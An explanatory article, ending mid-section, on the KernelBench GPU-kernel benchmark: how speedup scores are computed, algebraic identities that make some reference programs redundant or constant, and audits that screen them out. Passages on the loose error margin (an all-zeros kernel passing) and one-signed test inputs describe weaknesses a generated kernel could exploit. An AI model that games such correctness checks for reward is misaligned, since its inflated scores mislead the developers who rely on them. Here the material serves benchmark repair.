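# Removing redundant operations from kernel benchmark reference programs: algebraic simplification, speedup scores and benchmark repair

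## How a kernel benchmark turns a reference program into a speedup score

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of simple arithmetic steps at once. Neural networks usually run on GPUs because they consist mostly of arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension, a table has two, and a batch of colour images has four. A kernel is a small program that performs one or more tensor operations on the GPU. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly estimates the savings from kernels optimized for speed at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

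Most researchers don't write kernels themselves but use PyTorch, a Python library in which each operation, such as multiplying two matrices or taking a mean, calls a kernel that specialists have already tuned. By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, one operation at a time. This is convenient but often slow, because a GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, and each operation in eager mode writes its result to slow memory even if the next operation uses it immediately. Operator fusion avoids these writes by performing several operations in one kernel while the data stays in fast memory. PyTorch also offers torch.compile, which uses a compiler to fuse and rewrite operations by rule before running them.

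Optimizing a program further than the compiler does takes expert labour. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed for five years before a fast kernel appeared for its central attention step. Their benchmark of 250 problems tests whether language models can do such work. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Checker* that public rankings of models now use KernelBench-style verdicts, and that developers use them as the reward when training models to write kernels.

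### One problem from start to finish

A KernelBench problem is a short Python file containing a class named Model, whose forward() function contains the PyTorch operations. This class is the reference program. It defines the correct output, and its running time is the baseline. The function get_inputs() generates random input tensors of a fixed shape, and get_init_inputs() supplies any settings the program needs at the start. The language model is given this file and must return a class named ModelNew that produces the same output in less time. It may replace any of the operations and leave the others to PyTorch.

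One of the problems multiplies an input by a matrix of weights, halves the result, sums it and scales the sum. For a single row x of the input, with weights W and scaling factor s, the reference program computes

y = s × Σₕ ( ½ × Σᵢ xᵢ Wₕᵢ )

In eager mode, the reference program runs as four operations and stores an intermediate result after each of the first three. Ouyang and colleagues show a kernel written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that fuses all four. Each GPU thread processes one row, multiplying, halving and adding as it goes, and stores only the final number. The kernel still performs every multiplication in the formula, yet it ran 2.6 times as fast as the reference program.

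Before a speed counts, the output has to be right. The evaluation code draws five random inputs, runs both programs on each, and compares the results number by number. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the developers' own introduction to the benchmark, gives the margin as 0.01 in both absolute and relative terms, so a submitted value passes if

|new − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

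The lab describes this as generous, and chose it to allow for lower numerical precision and different algorithms. It also deliberately tested only the input shapes given in the problem. A kernel that works only for those shapes is acceptable, because the aim was to get specialised kernels with little effort.

Five random inputs cannot prove that two programs agree everywhere, and no general procedure could, because program equivalence is undecidable. Ouyang and colleagues support the choice of five with a small experiment on 100 generated kernels. Fifty were correct and passed on all five inputs and on all 100 inputs of a longer test. Nineteen returned wrong values and failed on every input in both tests. The remaining 31 crashed, did not compile or returned tensors of the wrong shape. The longer test therefore caught no additional mistakes in these kernels, which models generated in early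 2025.

The margin is the weaker part of the check because it can be far larger than the correct outputs. Softmax, for example, turns n numbers into n positive weights that add up to 1, so the average weight is 1/n. Du and colleagues found a KernelBench problem with n = 393,216, where the average weight is about 0.0000025 and the check allows errors 4,000 times as large, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. They also planted thousands of small faults in working kernels, and the official check missed 16.9% of the faults that some valid input could expose. Other users of the benchmark have tightened the margin. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system in which one language model writes kernels and another critiques them, sets it to 0.0001.

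The random inputs have varied too. The worked examples in the 2025 paper draw numbers from a bell curve centered on zero. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test as drawing them evenly between 0 and 1, so no input is negative. ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has no effect on such inputs, so a kernel that fails to apply it to them can still pass.

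If the kernel passes, the evaluation code times it. After three warm-up runs it times 100 more and takes the mean, and it does the same for the reference program. The speedup is the ratio:

speedup = running time of Model ÷ running time of ModelNew

If a reference program takes 2 milliseconds and a kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2. The measurement is fairly steady, since Ouyang and colleagues report a standard deviation below 3% of the mean across the 100 runs.

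How PyTorch runs the reference program makes a much larger difference. On a Level 2 problem with a three-dimensional convolution, a normalization and a mean, the best kernel from ten attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1 ran in 1.33 milliseconds. PyTorch ran the reference program in 1.29 milliseconds in eager mode and 0.719 with torch.compile, excluding compilation time. The same kernel has a speedup of 0.97 against eager mode and 0.54 against torch.compile. On the small problems of Level 1, torch.compile can be slower than eager mode because it adds some overhead. The 2025 paper mostly uses eager mode as the baseline.

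Hardware settings also affect the speedup score, because a slower reference program raises it just as a faster kernel does. Recent NVIDIA chips have a mode called TF32 that speeds up matrix multiplication at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the baseline and tested kernels on three extra kinds of input, the average speedup of kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means that they were on average slower than PyTorch.

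### Three levels and two ways of adding up

KernelBench sorts its problems by how many operations they contain. Level 1 has single operations, for which PyTorch usually already calls a well-tuned kernel. Level 2 has chains of three to six operations, which should run faster when fused. Level 3 has whole network architectures such as AlexNet, an image classifier.

| Level | Problems | Contents | Best model in early 2025, faster than PyTorch on | Best model in May 2026, faster than PyTorch on |
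|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Single operators | 12% | 52% |
| 2 | 100 | Operator chains | 36% | 65% |
| 3 | 50 | Full architectures | 12% | 38% |

The 2025 figures come from Ouyang and colleagues and the 2026 figures from *KernelBench-Verified*. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because each model had one attempt per problem in 2025 and five in 2026. But the 2026 kernels were compared with the faster baseline instead of eager mode, and had to pass the stricter tests.

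Both columns show a metric that Ouyang and colleagues named fast_p, the share of problems on which a kernel is correct and also more than p times as fast as the reference program. For N problems,

fast_p = (1/N) × (number of problems with a correct kernel and speedup > p)

Setting p to 0 gives the share of kernels that are correct, and setting it to 1 gives the share that run faster than PyTorch. The version of *KernelBench* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses p = 1 by default.

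The other common summary is the geometric mean speedup, the n-th root of the product of n speedups, which *KernelBench-Verified* computes over only the correctly solved problems. A single extreme speedup can raise the geometric mean a lot without changing fast_1, so a high average is a reason to check the individual results. Suppose a model gets one of four problems wrong and reaches speedups of 0.8, 1.5 and 40 on the others. Its fast_1 is 50%, and its geometric mean is 3.6. If the 40 had been another 1.5, fast_1 would still be 50%, but the geometric mean would be 1.2.

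### How the Level 2 chains came about

Level 3 took some of its programs from public code collections, while a script and a language model produced the Level 2 chains, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's introduction. The developers listed heavy operators (matrix multiplications and convolutions) and lighter ones that can follow them, such as activations, normalizations, and reductions like a sum or a mean. For each chain, the script picked one heavy operator and two to five light ones at random. The language model then wrote the PyTorch code from this specification and one worked example.

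A network's designer includes each step for its effect, but operations drawn at random can make each other redundant. A reduction can leave so few values that the next operation has nothing to work on, and a normalization can fix the value of a later mean. The developers cleaned up and verified all the problems by hand, but a chain with a pointless step still compiles, runs and returns a tensor of the right shape, so it doesn't look broken. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision, acknowledged that some composite problems tended to cancel themselves out and explained that the developers had included these patterns "to add complexity".

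One example is the convolution problem that DeepSeek-R1 attempted ten times, number 23 in Level 2. It is one of three problems that Zhang and colleagues left out of their evaluation because the reference program always returns zero. The normalization centres the values on zero, and the program then takes their mean. Four of the ten attempts passed the check. The fastest three took between 1.33 and 1.39 milliseconds, about as long as PyTorch, which suggests that they computed the whole convolution even though the result is always zero.

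### A softmax over one number

The clearest example needs only the definition of softmax. For numbers x₁ to xₙ, the i-th output is

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ ( exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ) )

With a single number, the fraction is exp(x₁) ÷ exp(x₁), which is 1 for any x₁, so computing x₁ is unnecessary.

One Level 2 chain does this. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a gallery of generated kernels from the Japanese company Sakana AI, shows the original program. A transposed convolution, which here enlarges its input, produces 16 channels, meaning 16 values for every point in a three-dimensional grid. The program averages the 16 values into one, adds a constant, and applies softmax across the one remaining channel, which always gives 1. It then applies tanh (a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1) and multiplies by 2, so every output value is 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.523. With the shapes given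 in the problem, the output has nearly two million identical values, and computing the convolution directly takes some 830 million multiplications.

Two generated kernels for this problem are both correct but do very different amounts of work. The one at Sakana AI loops through the convolution, computes the average and adds the constant, then discards the result and writes tanh(1) times the scaling factor. A comment in its code explains that softmax over a single element yields 1. The other kernel, on kernelbench-evo's page *2.13. 3D Transposed Convolution and Sequential Activations*, uses the same observation to skip the computation. It works out the shape of the output and fills it with the same value. The site lists its speedup as 100.64x.

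Both pages list the problem as number 13 of Level 2. In the 2025 paper, that number refers to the matrix multiplication with the 2.6-fold speedup, so a number alone does not identify a problem across versions of the benchmark.

The short kernel gives the right output for any ordinary input of the expected shape, so it does not rely on the loose margin or the small number of draws to pass. It also does not break the instructions. The standard KernelBench prompt, which Zhang and colleagues reprint in the appendix to *CudaForge*, tells the model "You are only limited by your imagination." It also tells the model to consider fusion "or algorithmic changes (such as online softmax)". Online softmax computes softmax in fewer passes over the data.

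Ouyang and colleagues also present a milder case of the same thing as an interesting algorithmic optimization. A Level 1 problem builds a matrix that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, and multiplies another matrix by it. A generated kernel skipped the zeros and scaled each row, for a speedup of 13. That kernel still had to read its input and compute an answer from it, whereas the one that scored 100.64x does not read the input values. The 100.64x kernel is correct and fast, but its score compares the time PyTorch takes to run a convolution whose result has no effect with the time a GPU takes to write one number two million times.

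## Kinds of removable work, with derivations

The known cases of unnecessary work in KernelBench reference programs, such as a softmax over one number, fall into four kinds. Some programs return the same values for every input. Some contain steps that don't change any values. Some multiply first and then add the products, although adding first would need far fewer multiplications. Some compute a sensible result with an inefficient formula.

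The kinds of removable work differ in how much work remains after simplification and in whether the output still depends on the input. One program can contain several kinds. The derivations below assume exact arithmetic. A GPU rounds its results, so a simplified kernel's output can differ from the original's in the last digits even when the algebra is right.

### Constant output

A program has a constant output if some step in its chain removes all dependence on the input. All the work up to that point is then unnecessary, and the later steps only turn one constant into another. This happens in Level 2 problems 80, 83 and 23, and in the original version of 13.

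Problem 80 is the quickest to derive. Zhang and colleagues give its chain as a matrix multiplication, a maximum, the subtraction of a mean, and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The multiplication produces a row of numbers z₁ to z_N for each sample, and the maximum reduces them to one:

m = max(z₁, …, z_N)

The code tells PyTorch to keep the reduced dimension, so the result for each sample is a row of length 1. The program then takes the mean along that row and subtracts it. The mean of one number is the number itself, so

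m − mean(m) = m − m = 0

Subtracting the mean to centre a row of numbers on zero is normal in a network, but here the maximum has already reduced the row to one number, so the subtraction gives 0. GELU multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so for z = 0 it gives 0 × ½ = 0.

In problem 83, a three-dimensional convolution and a normalization come first. The program then takes the minimum of each value and 0, clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and applies dropout. The minimum and the clamp allow only one value between them:

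min(v, 0) ≤ 0 for every v

clamp(u, 0, 1) = max(0, min(u, 1)) = 0 for every u ≤ 0

The minimum changes 0.7 to 0. It leaves −3 unchanged, but the clamp then changes that to 0. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero and scales up the others, so it has no effect when every value is already zero.

Problem 23, the convolution that DeepSeek-R1 attempted ten times, needs a little more algebra. Its normalization is GroupNorm, which splits the channels of each sample into groups and rescales each group to a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. For a group of n values v₁ to vₙ with mean μ and variance σ²,

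GroupNorm(v)ᵢ = (vᵢ − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All values in the group have the same divisor, so their sum is

Σᵢ (vᵢ − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) = (Σᵢ vᵢ − nμ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) = 0

because nμ is the sum of the values by the definition of a mean. If the group contains 1, 2 and 6, for example, the mean is 3 and the differences are −2, −1 and 3, which add up to 0. Every group sums to zero, so the mean over all groups, which the program takes next, is also zero.

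Sakana AI's version of this program adds 0.02 to the convolution's bias, with the comment "make sure its nonzero". This doesn't change the result, because it raises every vᵢ, and therefore μ, by 0.02, and the two increases cancel in vᵢ − μ.

After normalizing, however, GroupNorm multiplies each channel by a scale and adds a shift. These parameters start at 1 and 0, and the benchmark does not train them. The kernel on kernelbench-evo's page *2.23. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization Mean* fills the output with zeros and includes a comment that the constant is 0 "with default initialization". If all the shifts were 0.1 instead, the output would be 0.1, still independent of the input.

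Problem 13, with its softmax over one channel, is the case with a constant other than zero. Its output is always s × tanh(1), and the scaling factor s is a setting of the problem and not part of the input. The chain also contains a smaller redundancy. Before the softmax, the program adds the same constant c to every value, and this would make no difference even if the softmax covered all 16 channels:

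exp(xᵢ + c) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(xᵢ) ÷ (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = softmax(x)ᵢ

Problem 66 in the original set looks similar to problem 13. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists its operations as a matrix multiplication, dropout, a mean and a softmax, and reports that its output hardly varies with the input. A softmax over a single mean would explain that.

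In all these programs, the remaining work is to fill a tensor with a known value, and the time this takes depends on the tensor's shape. Problems 23 and 80 return one number per sample, so they write almost nothing. Problem 83 returns a full three-dimensional grid for every channel. Kernelbench-evo's page *2.83. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization and Post-Processing* computes the size of that grid and clears the memory, which is one of the fastest GPU operations.

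PyTorch's compiler does not seem to find such identities, or at least not the one in problem 23. When Ouyang and colleagues timed the compiled program, it took far longer than writing one zero per sample should take.

### Steps that do nothing

The row of length 1 in problem 80 comes from an option named keepdim. According to *torch.logsumexp*, PyTorch's documentation for one such reduction, the output with keepdim on has the same size as the input, except that the reduced dimension has size 1. This is convenient because later operations can refer to each dimension by the same number as before. But it also lets a program reduce the same dimension again without an error, even though only one number is left to reduce.

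The effect of doing so depends on the operation:

| Operation along a dimension of size 1 | Result for the single number v |
|---|---|
| Sum, mean, maximum | v |
| LogSumExp | log(exp(v)) = v |
| Softmax | 1 |
| Subtracting the mean | 0 |

The operations in the first two rows do nothing. Those in the last two erase the number, which is how problems 13 and 80 come to have a constant output. LogSumExp is a smooth approximation of the maximum, which PyTorch defines as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials:

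logsumexp(x) = log( exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ) )

With one number, the logarithm simply undoes the exponential.

Problem 18 contains four such steps in a row. It applies a matrix multiplication, a sum, a maximum, an average pooling and two LogSumExps. The sum reduces each sample to one number, so the last four operations return that number unchanged. Problem 44 averages over the height and width of each channel, which leaves a 1 × 1 map, and then averages over the height and width again, which changes nothing.

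A step can also do nothing because an earlier one has restricted the range of the values. Problem 7 in the list by Lange and colleagues applies ReLU and then LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small factor. After ReLU there are no negative numbers, so LeakyReLU returns its input. In problem 2, the program clamps its values, scales them and clamps them again. If both clamps have limits of 0 and 1 and the scale s is at least 1, the program can do without the first clamp:

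clamp(s × clamp(v, 0, 1), 0, 1) = clamp(s × v, 0, 1)

Any v above 1 ends up at 1 either way, and any v below 0 ends up at 0.

Dropout sets random values to zero during training to keep a network from relying too heavily on a few of them. It does nothing at inference, when the trained network is in use. PyTorch passes all values through unchanged once the program switches the model to evaluation mode. A newly built model starts in training mode, so dropout in a reference program is redundant only if the benchmark makes that switch or if dropout's input is all zeros, as in problem 83.

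Normalizations make some of the steps around them redundant. Problems 33 and 39 multiply the output of a matrix multiplication by a scale and then apply BatchNorm, which rescales each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1 across the samples in the batch. Multiplying a feature by a positive s also multiplies its mean by s and its variance by s², so

(sv − sμ) ÷ √(s²σ² + ε) ≈ (v − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε)

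The two sides would be equal if ε were zero. With the usual tiny ε they are nearly equal, unless the variance is also tiny. A negative s would reverse the sign of the result, but the magnitude of s would still cancel.

A second normalization can shrink to multiplication by a constant. Zhang and colleagues describe a Level 3 network, NetVLAD, that summarises its input as 32 vectors of 512 numbers each. The program scales every vector to length 1, joins the 32 vectors into one, and scales the joined vector to length 1 as well. Since each part has length 1, the length of the whole is

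√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √32 ≈ 5.66

One generated kernel uses this identity to divide by √32 without computing the length. This avoids squaring and summing 16,384 numbers per sample, but the kernel still has to multiply each of them by 1/√32. The identity fails if any of the 32 vectors is zero, because a zero vector can't be scaled to length 1.

A repeated operation is not always redundant. Problem 25 applies tanh twice, and problems 4 and 29 do the same with Mish, a smooth relative of ReLU. For an input of 1, one tanh gives 0.762 and two give 0.642, so neither can be removed. Other repeated steps can be merged into one. Problem 6 has two max poolings, each of which keeps the largest value in every small block of the grid. The largest of several maxima is the largest value overall, so one pooling over bigger blocks gives the same result. Problem 87 subtracts two numbers in turn, which is equivalent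 to subtracting their sum once.

Deleting or merging steps like these doesn't change the slow operation at the start of the chain, and the output still depends on the input. The saving is therefore modest, similar to that from operator fusion. In problem 18, the steps that have no effect handle only one number per sample, so even their memory traffic is negligible. The large saving there comes from the two steps that do have an effect.

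### Linear steps that can be reordered

An operation is linear if applying it to a sum of inputs gives the sum of the results for each input, and if scaling the input scales the result by the same factor. Matrix multiplications, convolutions, sums and means are all linear, apart from the bias that a network layer usually adds. ReLU, maximum and softmax are not linear. When one linear operation follows another, a program can often do part of the later one first without changing the result, and one order may take much less computation than the other.

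Problem 18 starts with a row x of K numbers. A matrix of weights W and a bias b turn it into N outputs, and the program adds them up:

Σₙ ( Σₖ xₖ Wₙₖ + bₙ )

The number xₖ occurs in all N outputs, each time with a different weight. Collecting these terms gives

Σₖ xₖ ( Σₙ Wₙₖ ) + Σₙ bₙ = x · v + c

where v is the sum of the rows of W and c is the sum of the biases. The kernel on kernelbench-evo's page *2.18. Matrix Multiply and Reduction Sequence* computes exactly this, one dot product and one addition per sample.

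A small example without biases shows that both orders give the same result. Let x be (1, 2) and let the rows of W be (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). Computing the three outputs takes six multiplications and gives 11, 17 and 23, which add up to 51. Summing the rows of W first gives v = (15, 18), and 1 × 15 + 2 × 18 is also 51 but takes only two multiplications.

At the sizes of a real network layer, the difference is enormous. Take a batch of B = 1,024 samples with N = K = 8,192. The original order needs a multiplication for every combination of sample, output and input, which makes B × N × K. The other order needs B × K multiplications, after about N × K additions to sum the weights:

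| | Multiply, then sum | Sum the weights, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 68.7 billion | 8.4 million |
| Additions to sum the weights | none | 67.1 million |
| Other additions | about 68.7 billion | about 8.4 million |

Counting additions and multiplications equally, the total falls from about 137 billion to 84 million, by a factor of roughly 1,600. The running time falls by less, because the GPU still has to read the data. At four bytes per number, the weights alone take 268 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues give the memory bandwidth of their GPU, an NVIDIA H200, as 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes at least 0.056 milliseconds. If the weights never change, a program could sum them once and reuse v, and then each run would only have to read x.

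The size of the problem also matters. The kernelbench-evo kernel is for an early version of problem 18 in which each row of x has only 10 numbers. That leaves little arithmetic to save, so most of the benefit must come from running one kernel instead of a separate one for each operation.

The same identity applies to the worked example with which this account of KernelBench began, the chain that multiplies by a matrix, halves, sums and scales. Halving and scaling are linear too, so

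s × Σₕ ( ½ × Σᵢ xᵢ Wₕᵢ ) = (s ÷ 2) × Σᵢ xᵢ ( Σₕ Wₕᵢ )

The fused kernel by Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the order of multiplication that requires more arithmetic. A kernel that summed the weights first would need one multiplication per input number, plus the final scaling. Lange and colleagues include this problem, number 14 in their list, among those with an inefficient reference program.

Problems 42 and 44 use the same idea with a transposed convolution. This operation takes each input value, multiplies it by every entry of a small filter, and adds the products to neighbouring positions of a usually larger output. Consider a one-dimensional input (1, 2, 3) and a filter (10, 1). The 1 contributes 10 and 1 to the first two output positions, the 2 contributes 20 and 2 starting one position later, and the 3 contributes 30 and 3 starting one position later still. The output is

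(10, 1 + 20, 2 + 30, 3) = (10, 21, 32, 3)

and its sum is 66. But every input value meets every filter entry exactly once, so the sum must also be (1 + 2 + 3) × (10 + 1) = 6 × 11 = 66. Where each product lands does not matter for the sum. A larger stride, which is the distance between the starting positions, would spread the products over more positions and leave their total unchanged.

With several channels, the sum over all positions q of output channel o is

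Σ_q y_o(q) = Σ_c ( Σ_p x_c(p) ) × ( Σ_k W_co(k) ) + P × b_o

Here x_c(p) is the value of input channel c at position p, W_co(k) is entry k of the filter from channel c to channel o, b_o is the bias and P is the number of output positions. Dividing by P gives the spatial mean. The kernel therefore needs one sum per input channel and one per filter, and never builds the output image. Many transposed convolutions also use a padding setting that trims the edges of their output. A kernel for such a layer has to subtract the products that fall in the trimmed area.

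For one image with 64 channels of 128 × 128 values, 128 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, the direct method takes 64 × 128 × 9 × 16,384 multiplications, or about 1.2 billion. The reordered version takes 8,192, one for each pair of input and output channels. It also takes about a million additions to sum the image and about 74,000 to sum the filters, but the filters need summing only once per batch.

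After the transposed convolution, problem 44 multiplies by a constant and takes the mean twice. The constant becomes one more factor, the second mean has no effect, and the result for each channel is a combination of input sums and filter sums. Problem 42 takes the mean once, adds a bias, and then applies LogSumExp across the channels. The LogSumExp has to stay because it combines many numbers, but it takes very little compute because there is only one number per channel. In both problems, as in problem 18, the output still varies with the input but depends only on certain totals. If the layer has no padding, shuffling the pixels within a channel would not change the output of problem 42 or 44.

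An ordinary convolution followed by a mean also allows a saving, but the formula is more complicated. Without padding, input values near the edge contribute to fewer outputs than those in the middle, so each filter entry needs the sum of a slightly different window of the input. This approach fails if a nonlinear step comes between the convolution and the mean. Problem 8, for example, applies a convolution, a division, max pooling and then a global average. A kernel has to compute the neighbouring convolution outputs to find the largest one for max pooling.

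### Wasteful formulations of a sensible operation

All the chains so far look odd once someone has done the algebra, since nobody would design a network that averages the same pixel twice. But Level 1 problem 12 (number 11 in the 2025 paper), multiplication by a diagonal matrix, has an ordinary purpose. It multiplies each row of a matrix B by the corresponding number in a list A. The reference program does this with torch.diag(A) @ B, which turns the N numbers in A into an N × N diagonal matrix and multiplies that matrix by B.

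By the definition of matrix multiplication, the entry in row i and column j of the result is

( diag(A) B )ᵢⱼ = Σₖ diag(A)ᵢₖ Bₖⱼ = Aᵢ Bᵢⱼ

Every term with k ≠ i has a zero factor from outside the diagonal, so only the term with k = i remains. If A is (2, 3) and the rows of B are (1, 4) and (5, 6), the rows of the result are 2 · (1, 4) = (2, 8) and 3 · (5, 6) = (15, 18).

If B has M columns, the full matrix multiplication computes N terms for each of N × M results. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that trains a language model to speed up GPU code, gives the reduction as order N²M to order NM. For N = M = 4,096, the number of multiplications falls from 68.7 billion to 16.8 million. The short version also avoids storing the diagonal matrix, which would have 16.8 million entries, only 4,096 of them from A.

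Substantial work remains, because the kernel must still read all of B, multiply every entry and write a result of the same size. Each entry of the output depends on the input, and no step is pointless, because scaling the rows is the whole task. Only the formula is wasteful. PyTorch can instead stretch a column of N numbers across the columns of B and multiply entry by entry, using a feature called broadcasting. Lange and colleagues fault the reference program for not using it. A programmer could remove nearly all the unnecessary multiplications by changing one line of Python, without writing a kernel.

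Two other Level 1 problems multiply triangular matrices, in which all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. For two upper triangular matrices, entry (i, j) of the product needs only the terms with k between i and j. Counting these terms over the whole matrix gives

N(N + 1)(N + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ N³ ÷ 6

so a kernel that skips the zeros does about a sixth of the multiplications. There is an important difference from problem 12, where the reference program creates the zeros itself and the identity therefore holds for any A and B. In the triangular problems, the zeros come with the input. A kernel that skips those positions is right only if every input has the promised shape. The extra tests by Zhang and colleagues respect that promise. They rescale the inputs or reverse their signs, but a zero stays a zero, so the matrices remain triangular.

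Some formulas move data unnecessarily without doing extra arithmetic. Level 1 problem 91 computes running totals from the end of a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 5, 3. The reference program reverses the list, takes ordinary running totals and reverses the result. A kernel that starts at the end does the same additions and avoids both reversals, each of which copies the whole tensor.

Level 1 problem 88 is on the borderline between removing work and fusing it. It computes an approximation of GELU, and Zhang and colleagues report that eager mode runs the formula as seven kernels, each of which reads from and writes to slow memory. A kernel by GPT-5.5 runs the whole formula in one pass, which cuts memory traffic to about a seventh, but it still evaluates the full formula for every element. The only work a kernel can remove is computing the constant √(2/π). Ouyang and colleagues show an earlier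 kernel for the same formula that hardcodes this constant as 0.798, and they count this as a small optimization on top of the fusion.

The table below lists the main problems. B is the batch size, and s is the scaling factor in problem 13. Problem 12 is in Level 1, and the others are in Level 2.

| Problem | Identity | Kind | Remaining work | Does the output depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
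| 12 | (diag(A) B)ᵢⱼ = Aᵢ Bᵢⱼ | Wasteful formulation | N × M multiplications instead of N² × M | Yes |
| 13, original version | Softmax of one number is 1 | Constant output | Write s × tanh(1) at every grid point | No |
| 18 | Summed outputs = x · (summed weight rows) + summed biases | Reorderable linear steps, then four steps that do nothing | Sum the weights, then one dot product per sample | Yes |
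| 23 | Differences from a mean add up to 0 | Constant output | Write B zeros | No |
| 42 | Sum of a transposed convolution = input sums × filter sums, plus bias | Reorderable linear steps | Input and filter sums, their products, and a LogSumExp over the channels | Yes, through the channel sums and any edge corrections |
| 44 | As in 42, and the mean of one number is that number | Reorderable linear steps, then one step that does nothing | Input and filter sums, and their scaled products | Yes, through the channel sums and any edge corrections |
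| 80 | m − mean(m) = 0 for a single number m | Constant output | Write B zeros | No |
| 83 | clamp(min(v, 0), 0, 1) = 0 | Constant output | Write zeros over the full output grid | No |

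## Auditing a benchmark for redundant reference programs

Three teams have screened KernelBench for flawed reference programs. METR removed 45 of 250 problems in February 2025, Lange and colleagues flagged 88 of 200 in September 2025, and Zhang and colleagues excluded 3 of 250 in July 2026. The counts differ mainly because the teams looked for different things. METR examined the numbers the programs return. Lange and colleagues did the same and also had a language model read the code. Zhang and colleagues looked only for programs whose output never changes.

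None of these methods finds every kind of removable work, so a thorough audit has to combine several. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort, which run the reference program a few times and require no understanding of its code.

### Output statistics

METR's filters remove a problem if its outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, vary too little between random seeds, or are too uniform along the axes of the output tensor. A seed determines the random values a program generates, so a new seed means new inputs, new weights or both. Lange and colleagues modelled their filters on METR's and set the minimum standard deviation across seeds at 0.01. They also added a filter, with the same threshold, that changes only the input seed. It detects outputs that depend on the weights but not on the input. For example, if a program multiplies the softmax of a single number by a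 random weight, its output changes with the weights, and only a test that keeps them fixed shows that the input has no effect.

The range filter finds outputs that are always zero, as in problem 80. It misses the constant 1.523 in problem 13, which the seed filters find. It also flags the Level 1 softmax problem, which contains no redundant work but is still a poor test because its outputs are too small for KernelBench's error margin.

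Large averages cause false alarms in the seed filters. The mean of n independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a mean over more than 10,000 numbers has a standard deviation below 0.01 and looks constant. METR's filters removed loss functions and mean reductions for this reason, and METR restored some of them by randomizing the variance of the inputs.

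Problem 44 averages a transposed convolution over all pixels. Its output depends on the input, but all four output filters used by Lange and colleagues flagged it. The program can be greatly simplified, but the filters probably flagged it only because the averages vary little. Problems 18 and 42 allow similar simplifications, and none of the filters flagged them.

The uniformity filter detects outputs that hardly differ along one axis, for instance from one channel to the next. METR considers such outputs unrealistically easy to optimize, since a kernel could compute one slice and copy it. In their tables, Lange and colleagues flag Level 2 problems 88 and 89 only for uniformity, and their language model found no inefficiency in either.

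Only some of METR's 45 problems are redundant programs, such as mean(softmax(x)), which is always 1/n for a row of n numbers. Others are recurrent networks that carried state over from one run to the next, which is a different flaw. The total is slightly uncertain, because Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later gave it as 43 without explaining the difference. METR expects that some flawed problems got past its filters.

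### Telling an identity from a coincidence

An output that stays the same across seeds may still depend on the input. One of METR's examples, relu(x − 2), returns only zeros when all inputs lie between 0 and 1, because x − 2 is then negative, but it returns 1 for an input of 3. A kernel that always returns zeros would be a distribution-specific shortcut here, whereas in problem 80 it would be correct for any input. Level 2 problem 9, which applies a matrix multiplication, a subtraction, a multiplication and ReLU, may be a real case. All four output filters flagged it.

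Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two situations by transforming the inputs. They run each reference program on the normal inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, with three seeds each. This makes 12 runs per problem, or 3,000 for the whole benchmark. A problem counts as constant only if all three seeds give the same output under every transformation. Applied to relu(x − 2), the test works like this:

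| Inputs | Range of x | relu(x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 1 | Always 0 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0 to 3 | Positive for about a third of the values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | Always 0 |
| Multiplied by −1 | −1 to 0 | Always 0 |

The tripled inputs reveal that the output varies, so the detector does not flag the program.

With the normal inputs alone, the detector flagged more problems, most of them deep Level 3 networks. The outputs of these untrained networks can be so small that they are lost in rounding error. A network can also return a constant because its ReLUs happen to receive only negative numbers, or because large inputs push an activation such as tanh to its limit. The outputs of all these false positives varied under at least one of the other transformations. Only the outputs of problems 23, 80 and 83 stayed constant under all of them.

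This is strong evidence but not proof. The program relu(x − 4) would return zeros under all four transformations, because even the tripled inputs stay below 3. Zhang and colleagues also derived the identity behind each of the three problems, which takes an auditor only minutes with so few candidates.

Rounding also complicates the comparison. In problem 23, the exact mean is zero, but a GPU may compute a tiny number that differs from seed to seed. The detector therefore needs some tolerance, but if the tolerance is too large, the detector will again misclassify small outputs as constant.

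The detector can't find a simplification that leaves the output dependent on the input. Problems 18, 42 and 44 pass the test, and Zhang and colleagues discuss them only because some models reached speedups above 10x on them. Finding such problems in advance requires reading the code.

### Reading the code

Lange and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, look for reference programs that are inherently inefficient or contain computations that don't affect the output. It flagged 74 of the 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2. Counting the entries in their two tables gives this breakdown:

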